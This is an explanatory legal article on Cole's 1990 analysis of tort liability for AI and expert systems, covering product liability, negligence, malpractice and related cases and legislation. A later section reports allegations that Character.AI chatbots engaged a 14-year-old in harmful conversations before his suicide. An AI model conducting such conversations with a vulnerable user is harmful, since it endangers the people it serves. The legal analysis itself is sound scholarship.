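# George S. Cole's 1990 article on tort liability for artificial intelligence and expert systems

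## The article, expert systems and the four doctrines

"Tort Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems" is an article on American tort law by the lawyer George S. Cole, published in the spring 1990 issue of the Computer/Law Journal (volume 10, beginning at page 127). A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation. An expert system is a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists to give advice or make decisions in one field, such as the diagnosis of lung disease. Cole asked which existing tort rules would apply when such a program caused harm, and considered four: product liability, negligence, professional malpractice and the rule for ultrahazardous activities.

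The article runs to 105 pages, from 127 to 231, according to the reference in Alheit (1997), *Issues of Civil Liability Arising from the Use of Expert Systems*. In an online post of December 1987, *Expert System Liability*, Cole (1987) already described the research as done and the paper as forthcoming. The post is also the best evidence of who Cole was. Its signature includes "Esq.", the title American lawyers use, an address in Menlo Park, California, and a Stanford University email account. These details suggest a practising lawyer close to one of the main centres of expert-system research, but they do not establish that Cole held a position at Stanford or had any training in computing.

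According to the summary in Kingston's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), Cole applied existing legal rules to different kinds of AI system and proposed no new rule for AI as such. Cole found the law of products "partially applicable at best" and preferred to treat AI as a service, but acknowledged that the law on this point was ill-defined. Services fall under negligence, so most of the argument that Kingston retells concerns the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a particular person or group. Cole argued that developers had to supply information carefully, provide simple checks for mistaken input, and tell purchasers about the system's limitations. For programs in which a mistaken input could directly threaten life, Cole suggested applying the rule for ultrahazardous activities instead.

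### How an expert system works

A toy medical program shows the mechanism. It needs only three rules:

1. IF the patient has a runny nose, a temperature and a sneeze, THEN the patient has a cold.
2. IF the patient has a cold, THEN recommend aspirin.
3. IF the patient is a child, THEN withhold aspirin and refer the patient to a doctor.

The first two rules come from Mortimer's *Computer-Aided Medicine* (1989), published in the same journal a year before Cole's article. The third is an added safeguard, because aspirin given to children with viral infections carries a risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness.

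The rules are stored in the knowledge base. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, compares them with the facts the user enters. Suppose a user enters the three symptoms. They match the IF part of rule 1, so the engine adds "cold" to its list of facts. That fact matches rule 2, so the engine adds aspirin to its recommendations. Rule 3 needs the patient's age, so the program prompts the user for it. If the patient is eight, the engine removes aspirin, provided that the designers gave rule 3 priority over rule 2. Many systems could also print the chain of rules behind an answer. Mortimer describes a further refinement in which the program gave competing conclusions numerical scores and accepted one only when its score passed a threshold.

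Without rule 3, the program will recommend aspirin for an eight-year-old. Every line of code still runs as its author wrote it, but the knowledge base lacks a piece of medical knowledge. A lawyer would find no counterpart to a cracked axle or a contaminated drug.

Real systems worked the same way on a larger scale. MYCIN, developed by Edward Shortliffe of Stanford, used about 500 rules to diagnose blood infections and meningitis and to advise physicians on antibiotics. Developers could separate its general reasoning program from the medical rules and use it with rules from another field. An offshoot, PUFF, was routinely diagnosing lung disease at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco when Mortimer wrote. Mortimer reports a test of a third system, INTERNIST, on 43 diagnostic problems from published cases. INTERNIST was right 25 times, the physicians who had treated the patients 28 times,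 and clinical experts 35 times. INTERNIST came close to the treating physicians but was still wrong on 18 problems, so some injuries were nearly certain once hospitals relied widely on such programs.

An expert system involves several parties. The domain expert supplies the specialist knowledge. The knowledge engineer turns that knowledge into rules a program can use. Clarke, in an account of knowledge-based software, describes this person as an intermediary between the specialist and the machine, and Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, quotes a description of the work as "intellectual cloning". The vendor sells the program and may or may not have developed it. The professional user, such as a physician, consults the program and decides what to do. The person harmed is often a patient who never used the program.

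In the aspirin case, the error could have entered at any of these points. The domain expert may have treated only adults and never mentioned children. Perhaps the expert did mention them and the knowledge engineer left the exception out, or the vendor sold a system for adult wards to a children's clinic without a warning. The physician may have accepted a recommendation that any colleague would have questioned. In the 1987 post, Cole predicted that the claimant's lawyer would name "EVERYBODY INVOLVED". American procedure made that a sensible tactic. According to Alheit, a claimant could pursue any or all of several wrongdoers for the whole loss, and those who paid could then seek contributions from the others.

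Tort mattered here because contract law often didn't help. The patient had no contract with the developer, and although the buyer did, Alheit notes that standard computer contracts frequently excluded liability for consequential loss.

### Lawyers ahead of the courts

Cole was one of several writers on the subject. Mortimer's article in the same journal followed Turley (1988) in *Expert Software Systems*, and other writers addressed developers and managers directly. Mykytyn, Mykytyn and Slinkman (1990), in *Expert Systems*, warned organisations that knowledge engineers, domain experts and users could all face legal scrutiny. They expected that, as expert systems spread, courts might stop regarding them as "simply passive computer software".

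A change in who relied on the programs prompted this writing. PUFF, in daily hospital use, raised many more questions of liability than a research prototype that advises only its inventors. Mortimer expected diagnostic programs for the home to follow, which patients would use without a physician. In *Law, liability and expert systems*, Cannataci (1989) likewise argued for a legal definition wide enough to cover systems for laymen as well as professionals, and connected the question with the law's separate treatment of goods and services. *What AI Practitioners Should Know about the Law Part One* (1988), the first part of a two-part guide for developers in *AI Magazine*, raised a more general worry, predicting that courts and lawmakers would have to re-evaluate old principles as machines took over cognitive tasks.

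Courts had decided very little about expert systems by then, so Cole and others writing on the subject argued from cases about other things. The cases Kingston lists from Cole's article include a claim against a statistical bureau over the insured value of a school that had burned down, a suit against a mobile-home company, and a decision about an eye doctor's failure to run a simple test. Much of what Cole and the others wrote is best read as forecasting, because such cases can support a prediction of what a court might do with a faulty program but can't settle the question.

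### The four doctrines

Judges made most of American tort law, and its details differ from state to state, though the states share its main principles. Alheit divides it into liability for intentional harm, liability for negligence, and strict liability, which requires no proof that the defendant was careless. Few people think a software company would intend to injure a patient, so the dispute over expert systems concerns negligence and strict liability.

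Professional malpractice is a form of negligence. Nichols, in *A Design Engineer's View of Liability in Engineering Practice*, also calls it "professional negligence" and applies the idea to engineers as well as doctors and lawyers. The form of product liability most relevant here and the rule for ultrahazardous activities both impose strict liability.

The doctrines also differ over pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. For example, an investor who loses savings by following a program's bad advice has suffered pure economic loss, but a patient who loses wages because a wrong prescription injured them has not.

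| Doctrine | What the claimant must prove | Usual defendant | Is pure economic loss recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused the harm | Anyone whose careless conduct caused the harm, including a developer, vendor or user | Usually not; the main exception concerns careless business information |
| Professional malpractice | A professional owed the claimant a duty and fell below the standard of a competent member of the profession, and this caused the harm | A doctor, lawyer, accountant or engineer, and sometimes the employer | Often, where a client loses money through the professional's error |
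| Product liability (strict form) | The product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and the defect caused injury or property damage | The manufacturer, distributor or retailer | Generally not; the buyer must rely on contract or warranty |
| Ultrahazardous activity | The defendant carried on an activity that the law classes as ultrahazardous, and the danger that makes it so caused the harm | Whoever carries on the activity, such as a blasting company | Generally not; the rule covers injury and property damage |

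The case of the eight-year-old and the aspirin shows how much depends on the choice of doctrine. In negligence, the child's family would have to show that a careful developer would have included rule 3, which means examining how the developer worked. A malpractice claim would be about the physician, and whether a competent colleague would have caught the bad advice. Under strict product liability, the family could argue that a medical program without the rule was defective, regardless of who left it out or why. A court could apply the ultrahazardous rule only if it put giving medical advice in the same class as blasting. The vendor could then not avoid liability by proving that it had taken every care.

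Alheit reports the usual reason for holding sellers of goods to a harsher rule than providers of services, which is that sellers can spread the cost of an accident over many buyers. That reasoning suits a program with ten thousand copies in circulation better than one that a developer wrote for a single hospital, and expert systems came in both kinds. Strict liability may also be a little less strict than its name suggests. A product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, and Mortimer thought that mistakes in a program's design should fall under negligence even where the program counted as a product. The missing rule 3 would probably be a design mistake.

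The table's exception for business information comes from section 552 of the second Restatement of Torts. Restatements are the American Law Institute's summaries of American common law, and they influence courts but do not bind them. Under section 552, someone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information for others to use in their business transactions can be liable for financial loss they suffer by justifiably relying on it. This exception could matter more than the general rule for a program that gives financial advice.

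The basic test of negligence has changed little since Cole wrote. Colorado Lawyer (2026) still lists duty, breach, foreseeability, causation and damages, and says that organisations make decisions differently now.

### Later use of the article

Alheit's doctoral thesis, for the University of South Africa, compared how several legal systems would handle harm from expert systems. It opens with two quotations, one from an 1894 South African judgment on adapting long-established principles to new circumstances, and one from the third page of Cole's article, which calls the changes in computing so far "minuscule compared to those soon to be realized". Cole preferred the service view, which leads to negligence, but Alheit recommended strict liability on the European model because an ordinary injured person would find it almost impossible to prove that a developer had been careless during a technical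 production process.

Kingston brought Cole's article to a different readership. Kingston's paper starts from a question in a computing magazine about which laws would apply if a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2023. It adds a smaller incident from Kingston's own experience, in which a hire car's safety system cut the engine as Kingston reversed too close to a hedge, and the engine would not restart in reverse gear. If the car had been sticking out into the road with a lorry approaching, the safety feature could have caused an accident.

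Cole's arguments apply to such cases because Kingston defines AI broadly, as any computer system that recognises a situation and decides that IF it exists, THEN the system should recommend or take some action. The braking system and the toy aspirin program both qualify. An expert system usually recommends an action and leaves a person to take it, while a car acts by itself, and Kingston thinks this difference is important for proving causation.

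Kingston's retelling condenses 105 pages into a few hundred words and preserves Cole's conclusions better than the reasoning behind them. Kingston concluded in 2018 that the law was still ill-defined on whether AI is a product or a service, as Cole had found in 1990.

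## Whether an AI system is a product or a service

In 1990, whether an AI system was a product or a service largely decided whether an injured person had to prove carelessness. Claims over services required that proof, but under section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product was liable for the physical harm it caused, even if the seller had taken all possible care and had no contract with the victim.

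The classification also affected whom the victim could sue. Alheit notes that wholesalers and retailers are strictly liable for defective goods they sell, so a shop could have to pay for a mistake in a program it had never opened. Kingston points out that in contract law, a product comes with an implied warranty of quality even when the seller gives no express one.

Courts had no settled way of classifying software. In contract disputes, according to Alheit, American judges classified a transaction that mixed goods and services by its predominant feature. They readily treated software as goods, in a few cases even when the supplier had written it for a single customer. But those disputes concerned buyers' rights against suppliers, and as late as 1997 Alheit knew of no American court that had ruled on a tort claim over injury from an expert system. Commentators disagreed about what a court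 would do. Gerstner, whose argument Kingston summarises, leaned towards calling software a product because a court had already held that electricity was one, while Cole leaned against doing so.

### Cole's case against the product model

Alheit gives more of the reasoning behind Cole's phrase "partially applicable at best" than Kingston does. Alheit goes through the elements of a claim under section 402A, citing Cole on most of them, and reports that Cole found difficulties with every element.

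Cole argued that an expert system is a product only within the field for which its developer designed it. The developer is responsible for the output as knowledge in that field, not for every meaning outsiders might attach to it. Cole drew on *Cardozo v. True*, a 1977 Florida case in which a woman sued the seller of her cookbook after she fell ill from eating a raw piece of one of the ingredients, a plant that was safe only when cooked. The court held that the bookseller's implied warranty covered the binding and printing but not the recipes. In Cole's view, the bookseller, unlike the author, was not selling information for people to apply. Similarly, a medical program written for doctors supplies knowledge to the doctor, who makes the final judgement about the patient. Cole concluded that such a program was not a product for the patient, though a program that patients used at home might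 well be.

This is the most ambitious step in the argument and probably the weakest. Prescription drugs also reach patients through a doctor's decision, and courts treat them as products. The doctor's involvement affects what warnings the manufacturer must give, and to whom, but it doesn't turn the drug into a service. The developer of an expert system is also more like the cookbook's author than the shop that sold it.

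Section 402A applies only to people in the business of selling a product. Cole thought a system designed for one customer fell outside the rule because it had no mass market. His view fits one reason for strict liability, which is that sellers can spread the cost of injuries across many buyers, but it helps only developers of custom systems.

The product must also reach the user without substantial change, which raises a difficulty for expert systems because their answers depend on what the user types. Cole regarded input mistakes as inevitable and thought that users had a duty to keep their entries within the system's field. But leaving out safeguards, such as a prompt to confirm an entry, might be unreasonable and make the developer liable. The difficulty seems overstated, since a car also responds to its driver, and turning the wheel does not alter the car. Alheit gives a better example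 of alteration, in which the user extends the knowledge base.

Cole's argument about defects is stronger. Courts often judged defects by how much safety an ordinary consumer could reasonably expect, and Cole observed that some expert systems will inevitably fail, since medicine cannot guarantee a cure. A rule that counted every wrong diagnosis as a defect would hold a program like INTERNIST to a standard that the treating physicians in its test had not met either. Expectations are easier to state for Alheit's contrasting example, a program that gives tax advice for one particular year.

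Finally, Cole thought that strict product liability should not cover pure economic loss, because developers can't foresee every commercial use of a system's output. This would exempt much of the field from strict liability, as many expert systems gave business or financial advice and could cause only economic loss.

These arguments better support calling product liability "partially applicable" than calling AI a service. They exclude custom systems and financial losses from product liability, and perhaps programs for professionals. A mass-sold program that injures its user remains a good candidate for strict liability. Alheit nevertheless lists Cole among the opponents of strict liability for computer programs.

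### One program supplied in three ways

Suppose a company supplies the previous section's aspirin program, which lacks the rule about children, in three ways. It sells thousands of copies to families, builds a version for one hospital, and sells a standard version to physicians, who consult it before advising patients. Mortimer considered the same three situations and compared the software market to the market for suits, which people can buy ready to wear, have tailored, or have altered to fit.

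| How the program reaches the patient | Cole, as reported by Alheit | Mortimer |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-sold for home use | May be a product, because it gives the patient a final medical judgement | Product: strict liability for manufacturing defects, probably negligence for design defects |
| Custom-built for a hospital | Not "sold" in the sense of section 402A | Service: negligence |
| Standard program used through a physician | Not a product as regards the patient | Hybrid: strict liability for the maker's manufacturing defects, negligence for the physician |

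They largely agree about the home and custom versions but disagree about the physician. On that point, Mortimer relied on cases about medical instruments. In *Magrine v. Krasnica*, a 1967 New Jersey case, a hypodermic needle broke in a dental patient's jaw. The court refused to hold the dentist strictly liable, because the patient had come for professional skill and the dentist was no better placed than the patient to discover the flaw. It thought the manufacturer should be liable. If a program is like the needle, a physician's involvement protects the physician from strict liability but not the developer.

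Turley, another writer of the period, reached a conclusion closer to Cole's. In Turley's example, an engineer designs a bridge with an expert system, supplying information at several stages, and the bridge later collapses. According to Alheit's summary, Turley treated the plans as the joint work of the engineer and the program, so the program in effect provided the engineer with a service, even if the developer had sold many copies of it.

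A program that physicians trust without checking is more like the needle, while one whose answers they check is more like the bridge. But this would make the classification depend on users' habits, which can change. Mortimer raised that possibility for COMET, a British program that advised doctors on the ethics and law of consent to treatment. Doctors normally used their own judgement before acting on its advice, but if medical staff came to rely on COMET as a standard tool, its maker might be in the same position as the maker of a defective scalpel.

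A different weakness of Mortimer's own scheme is that the legal test depends on how the rule came to be missing. Mortimer treated turning experts' knowledge into a procedure as design, and encoding that procedure as production. If the knowledge engineer never learned that aspirin is dangerous for children, the omission is a design defect and the family must meet something like a negligence test. If the engineer wrote the exception down and a programmer forgot to enter it, the omission is a manufacturing defect and strict liability applies. The harm to the child is the same in both cases, and only the company's records would show the family which mistake had occurred. Cole had raised this difficulty in the 1987 post, where he distinguished a programming flaw from a design flaw and asked who was responsible for a mistake at the boundary.

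### When information counts as a product

People who buy an expert system are mostly buying information, and courts had been inconsistent about whether information is a product. Several had held that aeronautical charts, which pilots use to approach airports, were products. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), the chart's figures were accurate, but its two drawings of the approach appeared to have the same scale when they did not. The court treated the chart as a defective product, although Alheit reports that it also found the pilot negligent for relying on the chart. According to Alheit, the judges in the chart cases paid most attention to mass production and the policies behind strict liability.

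*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) reached the opposite result. Two people ate wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher, arguing that the book was a product, like a chart. The federal appeals court disagreed, holding that product liability was concerned with the tangible world and that publishers had no duty to check the accuracy of their books. It compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. The court also suggested that software that failed to produce its intended result might count as a product, like the compass. That remark was not needed to decide the case, so it was not binding, and it came a year after Cole's article.

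The aspirin program resembles both. Its knowledge could have come from a home medical guide, which would not be a product under *Winter*. But readers of a guide must work out how it applies to them, while the program takes one patient's symptoms and recommends a treatment. That makes it more like the chart, at least when nobody with medical training checks the recommendation.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech also made courts hesitate to hold publishers liable. Alheit thought this concern mattered little for expert systems. Their knowledge consists largely of checkable facts available elsewhere, so withdrawing a program would not deprive the public of the ideas in it.

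### Proving carelessness inside a software company

The main objection to treating AI as a service is that the injured person would rarely win. Mortimer thought that someone suing for negligence might have no idea how a computer worked, and might need an expert witness to find the exact mistake among thousands of pieces of information and show what the developer should have done differently.

The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") allows a jury to infer negligence from the accident itself when the victim cannot explain it. Mortimer doubted that it would help, because it applies to accidents that don't normally happen without negligence, and even careful programmers leave errors in their work. Alheit was more hopeful about its use in American courts but thought it insufficient for South Africa, the subject of the thesis's recommendations.

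Alheit therefore recommended legislation modelled on the 1985 European directive on defective products, possibly with a cap on total damages. A developer could insure against claims and include the cost in its prices. Alheit was less consistent about which programs the law should cover. The thesis mainly concerns mass-market systems that ordinary people use directly, but its final recommendations would treat all software as a product, however the customer acquired it.

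The best reply for Cole is that strict liability removes less of the claimant's burden than Alheit supposed, because the claimant must still prove that the program was defective. For a program that gives advice, this usually means showing what information a better program would have contained or requested, which is much of what a negligence claim requires. Some of the duties Cole proposed are also easy to check from outside. For example, anybody can run the aspirin program and see that it never prompts for the patient's age.

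Lawmakers could also keep the negligence standard but require the supplier to prove that it was not careless. Alheit describes a European proposal on services that would have done this. Member states could not agree on it, but it would have dealt with the problem of proof without making developers pay for mistakes that reasonable care could not have prevented.

This reply works well for missing medical knowledge, but Alheit has the better argument about ordinary coding errors. If the inference engine sometimes skips a correctly written rule, the program is plainly defective, and it seems harsh to make the injured patient find out whether better testing would have caught the fault.

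### Garcia, the European directive and the AI LEAD Act

American courts still have no general answer to this question, but a trial judge partly answered it in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional characters. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app's design was defective. Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the claims.

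Conway treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself, but not for claims that arose from the ideas or expression in the conversations. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages. Garcia's complaint quoted many harmful conversations, but Conway accepted that the alleged design defects had made them possible. Negligence claims also went forward, so Garcia's case did not depend solely on whether the app was a product.

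The ruling resembles the *Winter* court's distinction between a tool and the ideas in a book, which is hard to apply to an expert system. For example, one missing rule can cause a program to recommend aspirin without asking the patient's age. The failure to ask looks like a defect in the program, while the recommendation looks like content.

Conway's decision was also an early ruling by a single trial judge, which other courts need not follow. Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and nobody had yet proved a defect. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

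The European Union settled the question in its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs a copy or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Under the new rules, both Cole's custom-built hospital program and the version that physicians consult would count as products. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Information as such is still not a product, so the directive does not cover an e-book about mushrooms.

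The directive also deals with the difficulty of proof that worried Alheit. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover pure economic loss, invasions of privacy, discrimination, or damage to property or data used only for professional purposes. An investor who loses savings through a program's bad advice must therefore rely on other law, as Cole thought they should.

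U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to bring product liability claims for harm they cause. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Product liability's move towards fault

Even if the AI LEAD Act or a higher court declared AI a product, American claimants might still have to prove something close to carelessness. The American Law Institute's third Restatement, published in 1998, reserves truly strict liability for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its intended design. A design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The test for warnings is similar, and depends on whether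 reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

This change was under way before Cole wrote. Mortimer reported the view that a jury weighing a design's risks against its usefulness is judging the designer's choices, as in a negligence case. The change matters more for software because very few copies of a program depart from its design. Most claims about software will therefore concern design or warnings, unless courts accept Mortimer's suggestion that encoding mistakes are manufacturing defects.

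In a state that follows the third Restatement, the family of the child who took aspirin would have to show that a program with the extra rule was a reasonable alternative. They could probably do so, since the rule is short and the danger to children is well known. But the same evidence would nearly prove that the developer had been careless. A harder case, such as one over a rare drug interaction that few specialists knew about in advance, might fail under both product liability and negligence.

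A product claim still differs in that it concerns the program rather than the conduct of a particular employee, and it can reach a retailer who did nothing wrong. States also differ over design defects. Mortimer mentions an Oregon decision under which the court assumed the manufacturer had known of the danger, so the claimant did not have to prove it was foreseeable. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that a design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The developer would then have to justify leaving the rule out, without the family having to explain how the program should have been written.

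## Negligence and professional malpractice

However a court classifies a program, the parties often argue about what a careful developer would have done. Cole's answer was that developers have three duties: to take care with information, to handle bad input sensibly and to disclose the system's limits. Kingston identifies some of the court cases behind these duties.

### Supplying information with reasonable care

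Cole based this duty on *Independent School District No. 454 v. Statistical Tabulating Corp.*, a 1973 decision by a federal trial court in Illinois. A school in Fairmont, Minnesota, had burned down, and its insurance did not cover the full loss. The district blamed a statistical bureau for miscalculating the building's value. The district had no contract with the bureau, and the bureau's figures had caused it only financial loss, two facts that would often defeat a negligence claim. The court still allowed the district to sue, without deciding whether the bureau had been careless.

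In the 1987 post, Cole listed six factors the court had suggested weighing. The right-hand column applies them to the vendor of an expert system.

| Factor | Application to an expert system |
|---|---|
| Whether the defendant guaranteed correctness | Vendors often disclaim any guarantee |
| Whether the defendant knew the claimant would rely on the information | Usually yes, since the vendor sells the program for its advice |
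| Whether liability would stay within a small group | Yes for a system built for one hospital, no for one sold to thousands of families |
| Whether proof is lacking that a correction reached the claimant | Counts against a vendor that repairs a rule without telling existing users |
| Whether an innocent party would bear another's professional mistake | Strongest for a patient who never saw the program |
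| Whether liability would encourage precautions | Yes, since developers can test a program before selling it |

Most of the factors favour the claimant. Oddly, the factor about small groups makes the developer of a custom system easier to sue than a mass-market vendor. Under Cole's reading of product liability, the mass-market vendor was easier to sue.

An Illinois appeals court took a narrower view in *Black, Jackson and Simmons Insurance Brokerage v. IBM* (1982). The brokerage relied on section 552, the Restatement rule on carelessly supplied business information. The court read the phrase "in the course of his business" strictly. It did not think that selling the brokerage hardware and software for processing information made IBM liable as a supplier of information.

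The bureau had delivered a figure, while IBM had delivered equipment for producing figures. An expert system is sold like IBM's software, but in use it is closer to the bureau's service, because the buyer provides the facts of the case and the vendor provides the knowledge that turns them into advice. A court could still follow the IBM decision literally, and Cole reported both cases in his post without predicting which would prevail.

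### Input checks and known limits

Cole thought that developers probably had to provide input checks that were cheap, harmless and simple. That standard echoes *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 Washington Supreme Court decision. Barbara Helling's eye doctors did not test her for glaucoma until she was 32, when she had already lost much of her field of vision. Specialists did not routinely test patients under 40, because the disease affects only about one in 25,000 people that young. The court held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was simple and could have saved her sight.

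By analogy with *Helling*, a developer could not excuse a missing check by showing that competitors omitted it too. If a user of the aspirin program types a temperature of 1,000 degrees, one line of code can reject the entry. *Helling* is weak authority because few courts have followed it and most let the medical profession set its own standard. Ordinary negligence law offers better support. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although few competitors supplied them. Cole made an exception for programs in which a mistaken entry could directly threaten life.

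A vendor can easily disclose a system's limits when it knows about a flaw. Kingston asks how a vendor could find and communicate an unknown flaw, and suggests that this depends on how predictable the problem is. A vendor of tax software should warn that its knowledge will go out of date, because tax rules change every year. It is less clear that the developer of a household benefits calculator should have warned that the legal definition of marriage might change.

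Official approval does not rule out liability. Kingston cites *Kociemba v. Searle*, in which a court held a drug company liable for failing to warn that its product was linked to pelvic inflammatory disease, even though the Food and Drug Administration had approved the product as safe and effective.

Gaps in a program can also be harder to notice than gaps in a printed manual. In RISKS-FORUM Digest (1987), an online bulletin about computer hazards, William Swan described a photocopier whose screen kept displaying an instruction to remove paper from the "duplexor". The help button repeated the instruction without explaining what a duplexor was. Swan thought the omission would have been obvious in a printed manual with no entry for the word, but was hidden on the screen. Similarly, nothing on the screen would show the family using the aspirin program that a rule about children was missing.

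### The investor who sold after the crash

Cole's post joined a debate about whom a user could sue over bad advice from a personal finance program. Cole imagined an investor, Joe, who told the program he planned to invest for 15 years. Joe followed its advice, then sold after "Black Monday", 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day.

The vendor almost certainly owed Joe a duty of care. Kingston reports that Gerstner had little doubt that software vendors owe their customers this duty, and thought the makers of expert systems should meet the standard of an expert, or at least of a professional. How the vendor sold the program would also matter. Wm Brown III, another contributor to the RISKS-FORUM Digest debate, contrasted a novelty covered in disclaimers with a program advertised as the answer to everyone's financial questions.

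The crash alone does not prove that the vendor breached its duty. Cole suggested that 15 years was too short for real estate and too long for bonds, and that over such a period the crash might look like a temporary aberration. Advice to buy shares could therefore have been sensible. A failure to ask Joe how long he planned to invest, or to tell him that the plan depended on keeping the shares through a fall, would be better evidence of carelessness.

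Even then, Joe would have trouble proving causation. Cole argued that Joe may have caused the loss himself by selling at the bottom. The index passed its pre-crash peak in August 1989, less than two years into the plan. Joe's case would be much stronger if the program had recommended selling, or if it had recommended shares even though he had said he needed the money within a year.

The knowledge engineer had to take reasonable care when turning the experts' methods into rules. Cole asked who should have realised that the program needed rules for "market psychology", the mood of investors. An engineer who never asked the experts how they judged it may have been careless. But Joe would have to show that such rules would have changed the program's advice before the crash, which many human advisers also failed to foresee.

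The domain expert's duty depends on what they knew about the project. Cole asked whether the experts had learned that the computer would do more than "crunch numbers". An expert who thought the program would only calculate returns had little reason to explain when to distrust the calculations. An expert who knew the program would advise the public but left out an important warning is easier to blame. Joe must again show that he would have heeded the warning.

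Joe also had to look after his own interests, and section 552 protects only justifiable reliance. In many states a jury can divide fault between the parties. If it found the vendor careless but Joe 40% at fault, he would recover 60% of his $2,260 loss, or $1,356. In some states he would recover nothing if his share of the fault reached half. On the facts Cole gave, Joe would probably lose, mainly because he abandoned the plan the advice was based on.

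### Why courts resisted "computer malpractice"

A malpractice claim gives the injured person some advantages over an ordinary negligence claim. According to Kaner's *Computer Malpractice*, professional standards are higher and better documented than the ordinary standard of reasonable care, so a lapse is easier to prove. Courts also refuse to enforce contract terms that limit damages for malpractice, though they may enforce similar terms against an ordinary negligence claim.

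The physician who consults an expert system is clearly a professional. A domain expert may hold the same licence but usually advises the knowledge engineer and never meets the patient, so the patient would struggle to show a professional relationship with the expert. Cole described professionals as "holders of a semi-monopoly" and doubted that their company could fully protect them from liability. Other experts might have to seek reimbursement from the company, depending on their employment contracts.

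Most courts have refused to put programmers and computer consultants in this category. The leading early case was *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979). A National Cash Register (NCR) salesman studied Chatlos's business and recommended a computer system that never performed several promised functions. A federal court in New Jersey held NCR liable for breach of contract but rejected a separate claim of "computer malpractice". It reasoned that technically complex work should not carry greater liability simply because businesses depended on it, and declined "the invitation to create a new tort".

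A later court gave a fuller reason in *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992). It said that clients place unusual trust in professionals because state licensing and professional codes hold them to higher standards. Computing had no such system. Kaner lists the usual marks of a profession, including licensing, a professional code, long training and a means of disciplining members, and finds that few or none apply to software.

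In 1986, however, an Indiana court held a software developer to the skill of well-informed members of its trade. In *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against an accounting firm that had helped a client choose a computer system. In the mid-1990s, Kaner counted one to five successful malpractice suits, depending on the definition.

*Chatlos* has less practical effect than it seems to, because claimants can still sue for ordinary negligence. In *Invacare v. Sperry* (1984), the customer argued that a computer system was so unsuitable that no reasonable person would have recommended it. The court accepted that there was no tort of computer malpractice but let the negligence claim proceed.

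Tobey (2018), in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, expects the resistance to weaken, partly because software engineering is becoming more like a profession. Tobey cites a licensing exam that Texas announced in 2012, but that evidence has since weakened. The national body that ran the exam dropped it after April 2019, by which time only 81 candidates had taken it.

Tobey's other reason is more persuasive. AI companies increasingly do work for which society already demands professional care, such as diagnosis, and the programmer may become the last human in the chain of causation. Kaner had similarly suggested that a company whose program provides medical or legal services might be sued for medical or legal malpractice. The Internal Revenue Service had already ruled in 1985 that the author of a tax program could count as a tax return preparer if the program gave more than mechanical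 help. A court that based malpractice on the service the program provides would not need to decide whether programming is a profession.

### Choosing and licensing the expert

Mykytyn and colleagues looked at an earlier stage, when the developer chooses whose knowledge to use. Kingston reports that they relied on two cases in which courts held hospitals liable for failing to select sufficiently competent physicians. A developer could similarly be liable for choosing an expert who was not competent in the program's field, or for failing to warn users that the expert's competence did not extend to other fields.

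They recommended using licensed and certified experts, partly because courts sometimes judge a professional's performance by the licensing body's standards. But a licence would not have saved the child in the aspirin case, because a fully licensed physician who treats only adults may never mention the danger to children. The developer also needs to match the expert's experience to the people who will use the program.

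Mykytyn and colleagues suggested licensing the expert system itself. There was some precedent in finance, where the Securities and Exchange Commission had required a share-recommendation program to register as a financial adviser. Alheit wanted to give the software industry professional status to raise the standard of programming.

### Karnow's objection about causation

All these arguments assume that somebody can trace the harm to a careless person. Karnow (1996), a San Francisco lawyer, argued in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* that this would become impossible for some future systems. Karnow expected programs to gather information and act without instructions. One example was a program that detected a user's phone calls and travel plans, then booked a flight through an airline's computer.

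In a more complex version, many programs from different makers would interact, and their combination might cause harm even though no single program had an identifiable error. Engineers could not simply remove the unpredictability, because people would use such systems to handle situations nobody had planned for. Karnow concluded that claims would fail tort law's causation requirement, and proposed a "Turing Registry" that would compensate victims without requiring proof that a particular program was responsible.

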